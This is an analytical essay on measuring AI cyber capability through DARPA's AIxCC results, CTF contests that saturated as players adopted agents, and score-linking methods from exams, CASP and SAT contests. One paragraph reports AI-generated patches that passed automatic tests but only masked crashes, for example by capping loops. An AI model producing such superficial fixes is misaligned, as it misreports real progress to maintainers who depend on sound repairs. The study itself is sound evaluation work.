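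Four of the nine flaws that every system missed were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. One PDFBox harness led to six flaws, and the easily reached ones kept stalling the program before a system could get to the deeper ones. Two more of the nine were in the file-transfer tool curl. They required the system to work through encryption steps without a mistake, and the language models kept getting those steps wrong.

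Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents on patching, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One was Claude Code, a general coding tool with no special security features, and the other was a minimal agent built for patching. They gave each agent a crashing input and the resulting error report, ran it three times, and had two people check the patches. Claude Code correctly fixed 33 of the 63 flaws and the minimal agent fixed 31. Together they fixed 36 different flaws, for about $340 in model fees.

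Human review lowered Claude Code's measured success rate from 84% of the flaws to 52%. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed all the automatic tests, but the reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Others changed what the program did in ways that the tests missed.

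DARPA's testing in the final was stricter, because it used crashing inputs from all the teams and the organisers planned to review patches after the round. Zhang and colleagues still found faulty repairs among the finalists' patches, but mostly at lower rates than among the simple agents'. Project maintainers might therefore reject the repairs for some of the 43 flaws that DARPA counts as patched.

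### Systems that stopped halfway

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and several systems did not last that long.

| System | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | Failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | No activity after phase 3 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | No activity after phase 4 |
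| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | Configuration error |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | Ran out of resources and crashed |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. It built most of that lead in the later phases, after its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

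The system from 42-b3yond-6ug placed sixth, but only Team Atlanta's earned more points for finding flaws. It missed out on most of the points for repair because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. The final ranking therefore badly understated its ability to find flaws.

Theori, a security company, finished third, behind Trail of Bits, because only 44% of its submissions were correct. Without the resulting penalty of 16.3 points, it would have scored about 227, ahead of Trail of Bits' 220.

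Breakdowns distort the ranking more than the pooled totals, because another system can find what a broken one misses, but they still lower the totals somewhat. The two simple patching agents fixed nine flaws that no finalist fixed, which brings the finalists' 43 to 52. If the finalists' patches were all sound, tools available in 2025 could therefore patch at least 83% of the planted flaws when someone supplied a crashing input, compared with the official figure of 68%. A six-day contest in which no human may restart anything is a good test of whether a system is ready for unattended use. It is less suited to measuring the most the technology can do, which a government worried about attackers would want to know, since attackers can restart a crashed program.

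### The flaws that nobody had planted

Finding a zero-day is more persuasive than finding a planted flaw, because nobody arranged for it to be findable. The systems found one in the semifinal, in SQLite. DARPA announced 18 from the final, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues list 25 across ten projects, with ten flaws in C and 15 in Java. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste says that engineers confirmed 27 real issues. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which coordinated the reporting of these flaws to the projects.

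None of the three explains the differences, but the most likely reason is timing. DARPA published its count on the day it announced the winners, and Carney warns in the slides that more information would follow once the reporting was complete. The engineers later tested the candidates over several rounds. The numbers also depend on when two crashes count as one flaw, which is hard to decide for the nine crashes that Zhang and colleagues list in PDFBox.

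Woeste reports that some of the confirmed issues were not security problems by the affected project's standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect errors of any kind when it reads a file, so they do not consider an input that merely causes an error to be a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the issues, and maintainers had fixed others before the reports arrived. The raw counts therefore overstate how many dangerous new flaws the systems discovered.

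The rise from one real flaw to 18 or more is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The semifinal counted only flaws in a limited set of edits, which the organisers had selected or written. The final had almost five times as many projects, and its full scans covered entire projects, so even a system that had not improved would have had far more real flaws to find.

### The evidence of progress that remains

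The best evidence is the 22 flaws, eight in C and 14 in Java, that the finalists found and the fuzzer missed. The fuzzer missed 29 flaws in all, so the finalists found about three quarters of those, even though they worked under worse conditions.

Language models probably account for most of this. Nearly all the finalists ran parallel fuzzers much like the one in the study, and only a few added other advanced techniques. The system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain added only language models to basic fuzzing, and it too found several flaws that the study's fuzzer missed. Some of the 22 flaws required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Others lay behind a check that randomly changed inputs almost never pass, but a model can understand the check by reading the code.

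This finding is limited because 15 of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system knew which change to examine. In C, those changes were about 200 to 1,400 lines long. Searching a change of that size is much easier than searching millions of lines for a flaw that may not exist. It is still useful to attackers, who can watch a public project for new changes and search them in the same way.

The final showed a large advance over the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. The machines in the earlier contest worked on small programs written for it, while those in the 2025 final worked on software that people use, some of it with millions of lines, and produced patches in the project's own source code. No single number can measure the advance, because the two contests set different tasks, including building working exploits in 2016. But it seems safe to say that no finalist of 2016 could have done what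 the best finalists of 2025 did.

The systems very likely improved from 2024 to 2025, given newer models, a year of work and $2 million per team, but how much they improved is much harder to measure. As a rough illustration, suppose the semifinal systems would have matched the plain fuzzer's 54% under the final's rules. The improvement would then be 32 percentage points instead of 49. The semifinal systems might have done better than the fuzzer, since they also had language models, or worse, since they would not have had its ideal conditions. A direct test would be to run the 2025 systems on the 2024 tasks under the 2024 rules. DARPA made this easier by requiring all seven finalists to publish their code.

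### Finds after the contest

When the contest ended, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database software Redis, by the end of this phase in March 2026. DARPA paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. Because $10,000 was also the most a team could earn for one project, the 83 may count paid awards and not everything the teams found.

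Individual teams also report vulnerabilities, some of which may be among the 83. FuzzingBrain lists 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and that 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and another 10 elsewhere.

These results show that the systems can find flaws that nobody planted for them. Confirmation by maintainers is also a tougher test than a crash in a contest. But the results don't extend the trend from 2024 to 2025. The teams chose their own targets, and nobody knows how many flaws those targets contained, so there is no percentage to compare with the 86%. The systems had also changed, because according to Cybersecurity Dive the teams had to adapt them to find unplanted flaws, write reports that people can read, and accept a wider range of inputs than the contest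 had used. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices.

DARPA now describes the competition as over, with the teams moving their systems into real use. Cybersecurity Dive's account of DARPA's later work covers extra prizes and briefings for infrastructure operators but mentions no new contest. Unless DARPA holds another, its record of AI systems' performance will consist of the results from 2024 and 2025. Even the 2025 results predate Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026 and considered too dangerous to release to the public.

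## Contests held every year: what happened to the scores as AI entered

DARPA's contests for machines have stopped, but the hacking contests that people play for practice, prizes or fun return every year. Their organisers never set out to measure AI, but once players began to bring chatbots and later agents, the yearly results became a record of what those tools could do. The scores changed little for several years, until some reached the maximum within a single edition in 2026.

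### Six editions of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon's student contest, picoCTF, uses the Jeopardy format and admits outsiders. In 2026 it drew 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams. Kearns and colleagues, whose university runs the platform and logs every solved task, compared the editions from 2021 to 2026. They looked most closely at the teams ranked 6th to 50th, a group that can solve most tasks but excludes the few exceptional teams at the top.

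| Year | Length | Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Share of these teams that finished everything in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 days | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 14 days | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 14 days | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 days | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 10 days | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 10 days | 100% | 0 | 18% |

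The solve rate rose and fell with no clear trend through 2025. The 2025 figure was lower than those of 2022 and 2024, although players had been using GPT-4 for two years by then. In 2026 all 45 teams solved every hard task, and the top fifty finished with the same score. A forecast based on the first five rows would have put the 2026 solve rate between 70% and 95%. The gap between first and fiftieth place was 1,500 points in both 2024 and 2025, although Kearns and colleagues see early signs of the change in 2025.

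The jump was sudden partly because a puzzle gives no points for partial progress. A tool that gets most of the way through a hard task scores the same as one that cannot start it, so AI can improve for years before the score changes. Players also changed how they used AI. *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), an essay by a player from a top international team, describes two stages. After GPT-4 came out, a player could paste a medium task into a chatbot and often get the answer, but chatbots still couldn't solve most hard tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding tool Claude Code, players could easily start a separate agent on every task and let them all run for the first hour.

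The median time to the first solve of a hard task also fell, from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This is weaker evidence than the figures for the whole field, because a first solve depends only on the fastest of almost 3,000 teams, and one well-automated team could have produced most of the drop. Across all participants, the solve rate on hard tasks rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard task, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. Among US middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five to one in two.

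### Was it AI?

Carnegie Mellon cannot see what players run on their own computers, so Kearns and colleagues infer the role of AI from the pattern of results. They also consider three other explanations for that pattern.

The tasks may have become easier. The organisers reply that the 2026 tasks used types of vulnerability that had once taken players days, but this is their own judgement, and nobody ran an unchanged system on both years' tasks to check it. The contest's length is less of a concern, because having ten days instead of fourteen should have made it harder to finish, and the 2025 edition also lasted ten days.

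Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the fast solves in 2026. A leak usually produces a late burst of solves among lower-ranked teams, but these came right after the opening, on new tasks, and from the top-ranked teams.

Their argument that the field did not simply become more talented is less convincing. They point out that newcomers did better while returning players did worse: 84% of those who came back before AI tools were common improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who came back after 2023. They argue that a more talented field would have meant improvement for everyone. But percentiles are relative, so many strong newcomers would push returning players down even if the returning players had become more skilled. The size of the jump is a better reason to doubt the talent explanation, since it would be strange for the share of beginners who can solve a hard task to double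 in a year without some new tool.

There is also some direct evidence that agents took part. The logs contain wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them. After Carnegie Mellon disqualified some players, several wrote in to say that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them unchecked. It is unknown how many of the 2,978 teams used agents, but AI is by far the most likely main cause of the jump.

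### Two more yearly contests

The contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, changed in the same way. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player at the security testing company recalls that only the winning team came close to solving every task in 2025, while 16 teams did in 2026. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) counts 688 teams in the 2026 standings. Every task had at least 25 solves. The player, who had come fifth alone in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. This is one person's guess, but unlike the official rankings, it compares the two fields against roughly the same human skill.

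Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports figures from the company's yearly contest for company teams, and they show a less clear pattern.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve, from the start | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Teams that solved every task | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The two rows changed mostly in different years. About 80% of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the new full clears came a year later. AI could have caused both changes, if chatbots first sped up the easier tasks and agents then solved the hardest ones. A change in the tasks would explain both equally well. The median covers all solves by all teams, so adding ten easy puzzles that everyone solved in the first hour would lower it even if nobody had become faster. Hack The Box calls the mix of difficulty "comparable" in one caption but warns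 elsewhere that it changed.

In 2026 the company also counted accounts that teams had registered for AI agents. It found 93 in 54 teams, but only 46 were active, and together they submitted 4.2% of the flags. That is far too little to halve the median by itself. If AI did speed up the contest, most of the effect must have come from people using it under their own names, which this count would not include.

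### AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same tasks

In November 2025 Hack The Box ran a separate 72-hour contest, NeuroGrid, in which teams with AI agents and teams without them attempted the same 36 tasks, which avoids the problem of tasks changing from year to year. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams tried at least one task, and the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

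That number depends a good deal on the averaging method. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each task and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve an easy task 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, and that the rates on a hard task are 3% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 6, so the average is 4, but the AI-assisted teams would have solved only about twice as many tasks overall. A task that almost nobody solved can therefore raise the headline figure as much as one that hundreds of teams solved.

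Teams that gave up early also widened the measured gap between AI-assisted and human-only teams. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. Among teams that solved at least one task, the AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the tasks and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. People also chose which side to enter, and those who set up an agent may be more motivated or skilled to begin with. Any human-only team that secretly used a chatbot would have narrowed the gap.

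The AI-assisted teams' advantage was smaller among strong teams, falling from 2.84 times in the top quarter of each group to 1.69 times in the top 5%. Their speed advantage was larger among strong teams, rising from 1.4 times as fast across all teams with at least one solve to about four times as fast in the top 5%.

The best human-only team solved all 36 tasks and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, which Hack The Box takes as a sign that AI has a ceiling. This comparison favors the human-only teams because there were eight times as many of them, and the best of a large group tends to beat the best of a small one even when the groups are equally able. There were also three tasks that no AI-assisted team solved, which is better evidence of a ceiling.

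It is also unclear how much of the AI side's work the AI did itself. Hack The Box describes these teams as people supervising agents. In *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), the builder of the agent that came fifth on the AI side reports solving nothing by hand, and only launching the agent and prompting it to try something new when it gave up. That agent found 38 of the 45 flags. Other teams may have helped their agents much more, so the 3.2 figure may combine results achieved with very different amounts of human help.

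### A ceiling above and a moving yardstick below

picoCTF's top score is now saturated. If the 2027 edition again shows 100% for the leading teams, it will be impossible to tell whether the tools have hardly improved or have become ten times better. A saturated contest still sets a minimum, since the tools in use must be at least good enough for those tasks, but it no longer gives a rate of growth.

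Organisers can still separate teams by speed, as picoCTF and BSidesSF now do to break ties, but differences in speed between teams using AI mostly reflect their automation software and budgets. The leading teams at BSidesSF had software that watched for new tasks, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag that appeared. The winner ran several models side by side, with a small one for quick solves and a large one for difficult tasks, while another model passed useful discoveries between them. The Include Security player, who gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-sentence prompt on a $100-a-month subscription, solved almost every task but finished well outside the top ten.

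Comparing AI systems with human contestants also fails because the contestants now use AI themselves. An AI system that stayed the same from 2025 to 2026 would have dropped in the rankings. One that improved as quickly as everyone else's tools would have kept its place, so the rankings would have shown no progress.

"A person with AI" can't serve as a new fixed standard either, because the person's score depends on how well they use the tool. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written tasks. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 players an AI assistant and recorded their conversations with it. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same tasks without human help. The best combination cost about $96 in model fees and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points,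 which would have put it second among the human teams.

Picking the best of 12 after the event somewhat overstates the agents' performance. Still, the recorded conversations suggest that most teams fell behind because players wrote vague prompts, left out facts the model needed, or repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer. Agents that chose their own next step avoided these mistakes. Scores from AI-assisted people can therefore understate what the same models would do on their own.

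### The argument among players

This is a loss for many players. According to the essay on kabir.au, the scoreboard now measures how well a team can automate and how much it will spend, and beginners have lost a ladder they could climb by getting better. The essay disputes the comparison some people make to chess engines, which made chess players stronger, because players train with engines but may not use them during a game. Others point out that AI still cannot solve everything at DEF CON. According to the essay, few people ever reach such a final, and agents may decide who gets in because the qualifying rounds are easier.

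People who want to track AI have less to regret than the players do, because a scoreboard that reflects the power of agents is close to what they want. Their problem is that each score includes an unknown amount of human help, and the top scores are all the same. For tracking, the players' proposed remedies should therefore be judged by whether they would make growth in AI ability easier to see.

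### Keeping AI out

LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, has banned generative AI, including autocomplete in a code editor. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* calls it "insane" that the best way to compete had become to optimise one's agents instead of learning a subject. EPFL (2026) reports that ten teams with 80 players in total came to the on-site final, which lasted eight hours and had about 20 tasks. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843, a much wider spread than picoCTF's fifty-way tie, but the contests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the ban.

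A contest that bans AI can't measure it directly, but it could supply a clean human baseline, which is now rare. If someone ran agents on the same tasks on the same day, the results would show how AI compares with skilled people working without it. A few physical tasks would have to be left out, such as one in which players used string to fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool.

A ban is much harder to enforce online. sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026*, an organiser's account of a contest with AI rules, describes setting simple tasks that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but that a language model would solve almost at once. Players had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so nobody could explain a burst of quick answers by saying they had been saving them up. This catches careless cheats, but a player can evade it by waiting half an hour before submitting the agent's flag.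 UMassCTF instead opened an "Old Fashioned" division for teams that did not want to compete against autonomous agents.

Holding a contest in person does not keep AI out unless the organisers also forbid it. In August 2026, a team from the South Korean company AUTOCRYPT beat a field of 83 teams at the Car Hacking Village, a DEF CON side contest on vehicles and their electronics. Walford (2026), in *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*, calls the win a first in the event's history. ThreatCluster (2026), summarising a press release in *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition*, adds that the team solved every task in 25 of the 50 hours and used several AI agents. The company sells security products, so it had a motive to stress the agents' part in the win.

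### Changing how points are awarded

OtterSec's $100,000 fund supports organisers who try alternatives to ordinary Jeopardy scoring. Debono traces the problem to absolute scoring, in which a solve is worth a fixed number of points and everyone has the same maximum score. He thinks writing harder tasks only postpones the problem, because organisers cannot keep pace with new models.

The simplest fix is to give the hardest tasks far more points. Suppose agents can solve 19 tasks worth 50 points each but not the 20th, worth 1,000. Most good teams then finish on 950, and any team that solves the last task gets 1,950. This produces a winner again, but the gap depends on a single task, and one lucky idea can decide it. Once a new model can solve that task, the teams are tied again. Debono also doubts that the approach can last.

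In the attack and defence format, teams compete against each other, so they cannot all reach the top together. However, this makes growth harder to track. *DEF CON CTF 2018* splits its results into attack, defence and king-of-the-hill points. The top scores were exactly 400 for attack, 400 for defence (shared by two teams) and 200 for king of the hill. These round figures suggest that the organisers scaled each category to its best team. If so, the top attack score would still be 400 even if every team became twice as good. Debono adds that results often depend on things other than finding and fixing flaws, such as scrambling a team's own compiled programs to make them hard to analyse, or automatically copying a rival's exploit.

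Live defence has not become too easy for AI. In a 2026 contest for college students, a team of up to 32 AI agents supplied by Anthropic came seventh of 11, according to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The New York Times, 2026). The other ten teams had eight students each. The AI team's rank partly reflects who attacked it, because two attackers with their own AI agents took on that team while their colleagues attacked the students.

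In king of the hill, each team submits a program or strategy, which the organisers run repeatedly against the other teams' entries. Debono built such a task in June 2026 around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server and then write bots to win matches. He thought the ranking reflected each team's effort well, but he does not know how to achieve the same for web security or cryptography. Some teams also gained from studying their opponents more than the problem. He criticises the usual practice of summing points from every round, because a team that finds the best solution late can never catch up. Counting only each team's best rounds would fix that.

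King of the hill scores are also relative, but each entry is a working program, so organisers could enter the winning bot of 2026 again in 2027. This would show whether the new bots were better or merely had weaker opponents. Debono does not mention this advantage.

Shapira expects contests to split into one kind for people and another for machines. The second kind already exists. In AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at DEF CON in August 2026, only autonomous agents could interact with the targets, and the organisers say they removed the advantage of expensive hardware. South Korea's science ministry has moved in the same direction with its yearly AI hacking defence contest. *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026) reports that the final used four Korean AI models and included a hidden task in which players had to build an agent. Fixing the models and the computing power makes entrants easier to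 compare within a year, but the results then show what those particular models can do, which may be well short of the best available.

### The hardest contests

DEF CON's main CTF should be among the last to saturate. It has run every year since 1996, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), and only 12 teams reached the 2025 final. Include Security reports that language models helped greatly with two tasks in that final and little with the rest. Members of a leading team told the company in 2026 that top contests still had good tasks that were hard for AI, especially ones about the poorly documented internals of large programs, but stronger models have come out since then.

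A new group takes over the DEF CON contest every few years and brings its own ideas, so the series is long but not uniform. DEF CON most recently handed the contest to the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, in 2026. The evidence for that year comes from the qualifying round in May, which 686 teams entered. The rules allowed AI as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by members of a Brazilian team that came 28th, describes two tasks that show how hard such results are to interpret.

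In one task, the players had a recording of radio signals from an imaginary classroom voting system. They worked out most of the signal correctly, then set agents to try one decoding after another, but none worked. Each tone stood for a letter, and the recording held none of the votes or student numbers that players would expect from the story. The team considers it a poor task, with some justification. Include Security's contacts also say that guesswork is hard for AI, so an organiser who selects tasks because agents fail on them may end up with puzzles that test luck.

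The other task gave players photographs of paper strips printed with fragments of network traffic. People typed out the fragments, and one of them realised that a checksum, a number computers use to detect errors, could narrow down a missing password-like code. The method failed until a player asked an agent to work out the exact second a server had sent its reply. With that, the team got the flag. The scoreboard recorded one solve and doesn't show that both the people and the agent were needed.

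An AI system competed under its own name at Codegate, a large South Korean contest, in July 2026 and came 18th in the general division of the on-site final. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, relays the assessment that AI still could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. One system's rank is not enough to establish this, since a better-built agent might have placed much higher, but a repeat in 2027 would be informative. Anthropic's Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF in April 2025, which made that contest an ideal place to watch for the first signs of success, but according to kabir.au it no longer runs.

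## Linking the scores of different years

Scores from two editions of a contest are hard to compare. If organisers reuse the tasks, entrants may already have the answers, because players post solutions online and AI companies train their models on text from the web. If organisers write new tasks, a higher score could mean better systems or easier tasks, as with the jump in picoCTF scores in 2026.

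Testing bodies have the same difficulty with exams and deal with it by linking, which means using something that stays the same between two editions to put both sets of results on one scale. In a hacking contest, the constant element could be a few secret tasks, an unchanged AI system, or the time people need to solve a task. Organizers of hacking contests have hardly tried linking, but organizers of contests in other fields have used it for decades.

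### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest formula for linking is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, measured in the same units:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

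Suppose a contest has two editions, and the tasks within each edition are equally hard. The organisers run the same reference system, unchanged, in both.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system solves | 50% | 27% |
| Best system solves | 73% | 73% |
| Difficulty of the tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Ability of the best system | 1 | 2 |

The scale has no natural zero, so we set the reference system's ability to 0. In year 1 it solves half the tasks, so their difficulty is also 0. The best system solves 73%, which puts its ability one unit above the tasks' difficulty, at 1. In year 2 the reference system's ability is still 0, but it solves only 27% of the tasks, so their difficulty is now 1. The best system again solves 73%, so its ability is now 2. The top score stayed at 73%, but the best system's lead over the reference system doubled from one unit to two.

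In a real contest the tasks differ in difficulty, and statisticians estimate each task's difficulty from the record of which systems solved it. They need results for every task, and a total score is a poor substitute, especially if it also counts things other than solved tasks. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* gives the weights that the organisers of the CSAW contest for language models used. In 2024, solved tasks counted for 50%, creativity for 30% and presentation for 20%. In 2025, solved tasks counted for 30%, creativity for 50% and presentation again for 20%. A team with 80% for solved tasks, 50% for creativity and full marks for presentation would have scored 75 in 2024 and 69 in 2025, before any bonus.

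### How many tasks it takes

The worked example treats the percentages as exact, but a system that solves half of 20 tasks might have solved eight or twelve of another 20 that were just as hard. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its estimated position relative to the tasks is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

With 20 tasks, the error is 0.45 units for a share of 50% and 0.50 units for a share of 73% or 27%. The growth in the best system's lead depends on all four percentages in the table, so its error is √(0.45² + 0.50² + 0.50² + 0.50²), or about 0.98 units. That is nearly as large as the estimated growth of one unit.

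| Tasks in each edition | 95% range for the growth in the lead |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.9 to 2.9 |
| 63 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 250 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

With 20 tasks, the organisers could not tell a doubled lead from a shrinking one. Even 63 tasks, the number of flaws planted in the AIxCC final, would not quite be enough to show that the lead had grown. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Organisers can reduce it more easily by running the reference system several times on each task, but this only averages out the luck of individual runs. The tasks could still happen to suit one system better than the other.

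These ranges are for a single pair of editions. A trend over five or six editions would be easier to detect, which is one reason to keep a contest going.

### Secret tasks used again

Anchor tasks are tasks that the organisers keep secret and reuse. Suppose they write 40 tasks for the first year's contest and publish 30 of them afterwards. In the second year, they mix the ten unpublished tasks with 30 new ones, without telling anyone which are which. If the second year's systems do better on those ten than the first year's did, the systems have improved.

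The anchors also show how hard the new tasks are. If the second year's systems solve half of the anchors and a third of the new tasks, the new tasks are about 0.7 units harder. The organisers can then hold back some of the new tasks as anchors for the third year and retire the oldest ones. Each step adds error, so a comparison between the first and tenth editions would be much less certain than one between consecutive editions.

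The main difficulty with anchors is keeping them secret. In an ordinary CTF, hundreds of teams download the files, and any of them can keep a copy. Anchors are more practical in a contest like AIxCC, where the teams hand over their systems and the organisers run them. But most AIxCC systems sent parts of the code they were examining to commercial AI models, so the companies providing those models received parts of the tasks. An organiser would need those companies to agree not to keep or train on this material, or would have to allow only models that run on the organiser's own machines.

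Organisers can also watch for leaks by comparing anchors that used to be equally hard. If systems suddenly do much better on one of them, it has probably leaked, and the organisers should drop it. The CSAW organisers, who take their tasks from existing CSAW collections, forbid public write-ups and read the logs. They give no points for a flag that appears without the steps that lead to it. This should catch copying, but a model that memorised a solution in training could still produce a log with all the right steps.

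### An unchanged system in every edition

A reference system avoids the secrecy problem because the tasks can all be new. The best example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, in which entrants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* calls progress difficult to assess, in large part because each edition has different proteins. A subtler problem is that the scored units tend to get larger and harder as the entrants improve, because the assessors may count two segments of a protein as one unit if some entrant places them correctly relative to each other.

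To compare the 2022 and 2024 editions, the assessors used ColabFold, a public tool based on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. The table combines results from two papers. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers single proteins, scored from 0 to 100, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers complexes (groups of proteins that bind together), scored from 0 to 1.

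| | Best entrant, 2022 → 2024 | ColabFold, 2022 → 2024 | Lead, 2022 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 71.6 → 77.4 | 64.7 → 72.2 | 6.9 → 5.2 |
| Complexes with antibodies | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.29 → 0.42 |
| Other complexes | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

The antibody results look much like the worked example. The top score fell slightly, but ColabFold's score fell sharply, so the targets were probably harder and the best entrants had increased their lead over ColabFold. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because each edition had only eight such targets.

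Nearly all of the apparent progress on single proteins disappears when the raw scores are compared with those of the reference system, ColabFold. A smaller lead over ColabFold doesn't prove that the entrants got worse, though, because an easy protein leaves little room to beat it. The assessors therefore paired proteins from the two editions on which ColabFold had scored about the same. The best predictions for these differed negligibly, averaging 80.80 in 2022 and 81.01 in 2024. For the other complexes, the same method gave 0.67 and 0.72, a difference that could still be due to chance. The assessors also repeatedly drew samples of 2022 targets about as hard as those of 2024. Results on these samples were rarely as good as the 2024 result, and the assessors concluded that there had been moderate progress.

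ColabFold was not quite a fixed reference, because between the editions its databases grew and it moved to newer versions of AlphaFold's trained networks. If these updates improved it, the 2024 targets looked easier than they were, and the comparison understates progress. This strengthens the conclusion about the antibody targets, since ColabFold still did far worse on them even with the updates.

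A hacking contest would have to be more careful, because an agent that calls a commercial AI model can change without its owner touching it, or stop working when the company withdraws the model. The AIxCC finalists published their code, but much of it depends on such models. The organisers should build a reference system on a model whose weights they can download, and store those weights with the scaffold and every tool the system uses. The system should not search the web, because the web also changes. When a reference becomes too weak to be useful, the organisers can run its replacement alongside it for one edition to measure the gap between them.

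### Old systems on new tasks

Organisers who never chose a reference system can create one afterwards by running past entrants on the latest tasks. Researchers have done this for SAT solvers, programs that either find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true or prove that none exist. The first SAT contest took place in 1992, and the current yearly series began in 2002.

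Some experts had claimed that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. To test this, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, ran past winning solvers on the same hardware, with 5,000 seconds for each problem. Their later talk, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (2024), reports that of the 400 problems set in 2022, the 1992 winner solved 14, the 2002 winner 49, the 2012 winner 201 and the 2022 winner 281. Biere and his co-authors had all organised or entered these contests, and they acknowledge that the result suits them, but it is hard to see how bias could explain a gap this large. Newer solvers also did better on the problems of 2002 and 2011, so the choice of modern problems cannot fully explain the gap.

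One pair of years gave a stranger result.

| | Solved of 400 problems from 2022 | Solved of 400 problems from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2022 | 281 | 232 |
| Winner of 2023 | 272 | 285 |

On the 2023 problems, the new winner was far ahead of the old one, by about 0.6 units if all the problems were equally hard. On the 2022 problems it was about 0.1 units behind, even though both solvers attempted the same problems in each comparison. An organiser who had only run the old winner on the new problems would therefore have reported a large advance. Entrants in this contest supply many of the problems, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted problems that suited their new techniques.

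It is therefore worth running every system on every edition's tasks. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search engines run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides an early example. Each year entrants received a large collection of documents and 50 new questions, and assessors judged the relevance of the documents their systems found. Cornell University ran the seven yearly versions of its SMART system on all seven question sets from 1992 to 1998. Voorhees and Harman report in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)* that the 1998 version did markedly better than the 1992 version on every set. They estimate that a system that would once have found three relevant documents among its top ten would find six by the time of their paper.

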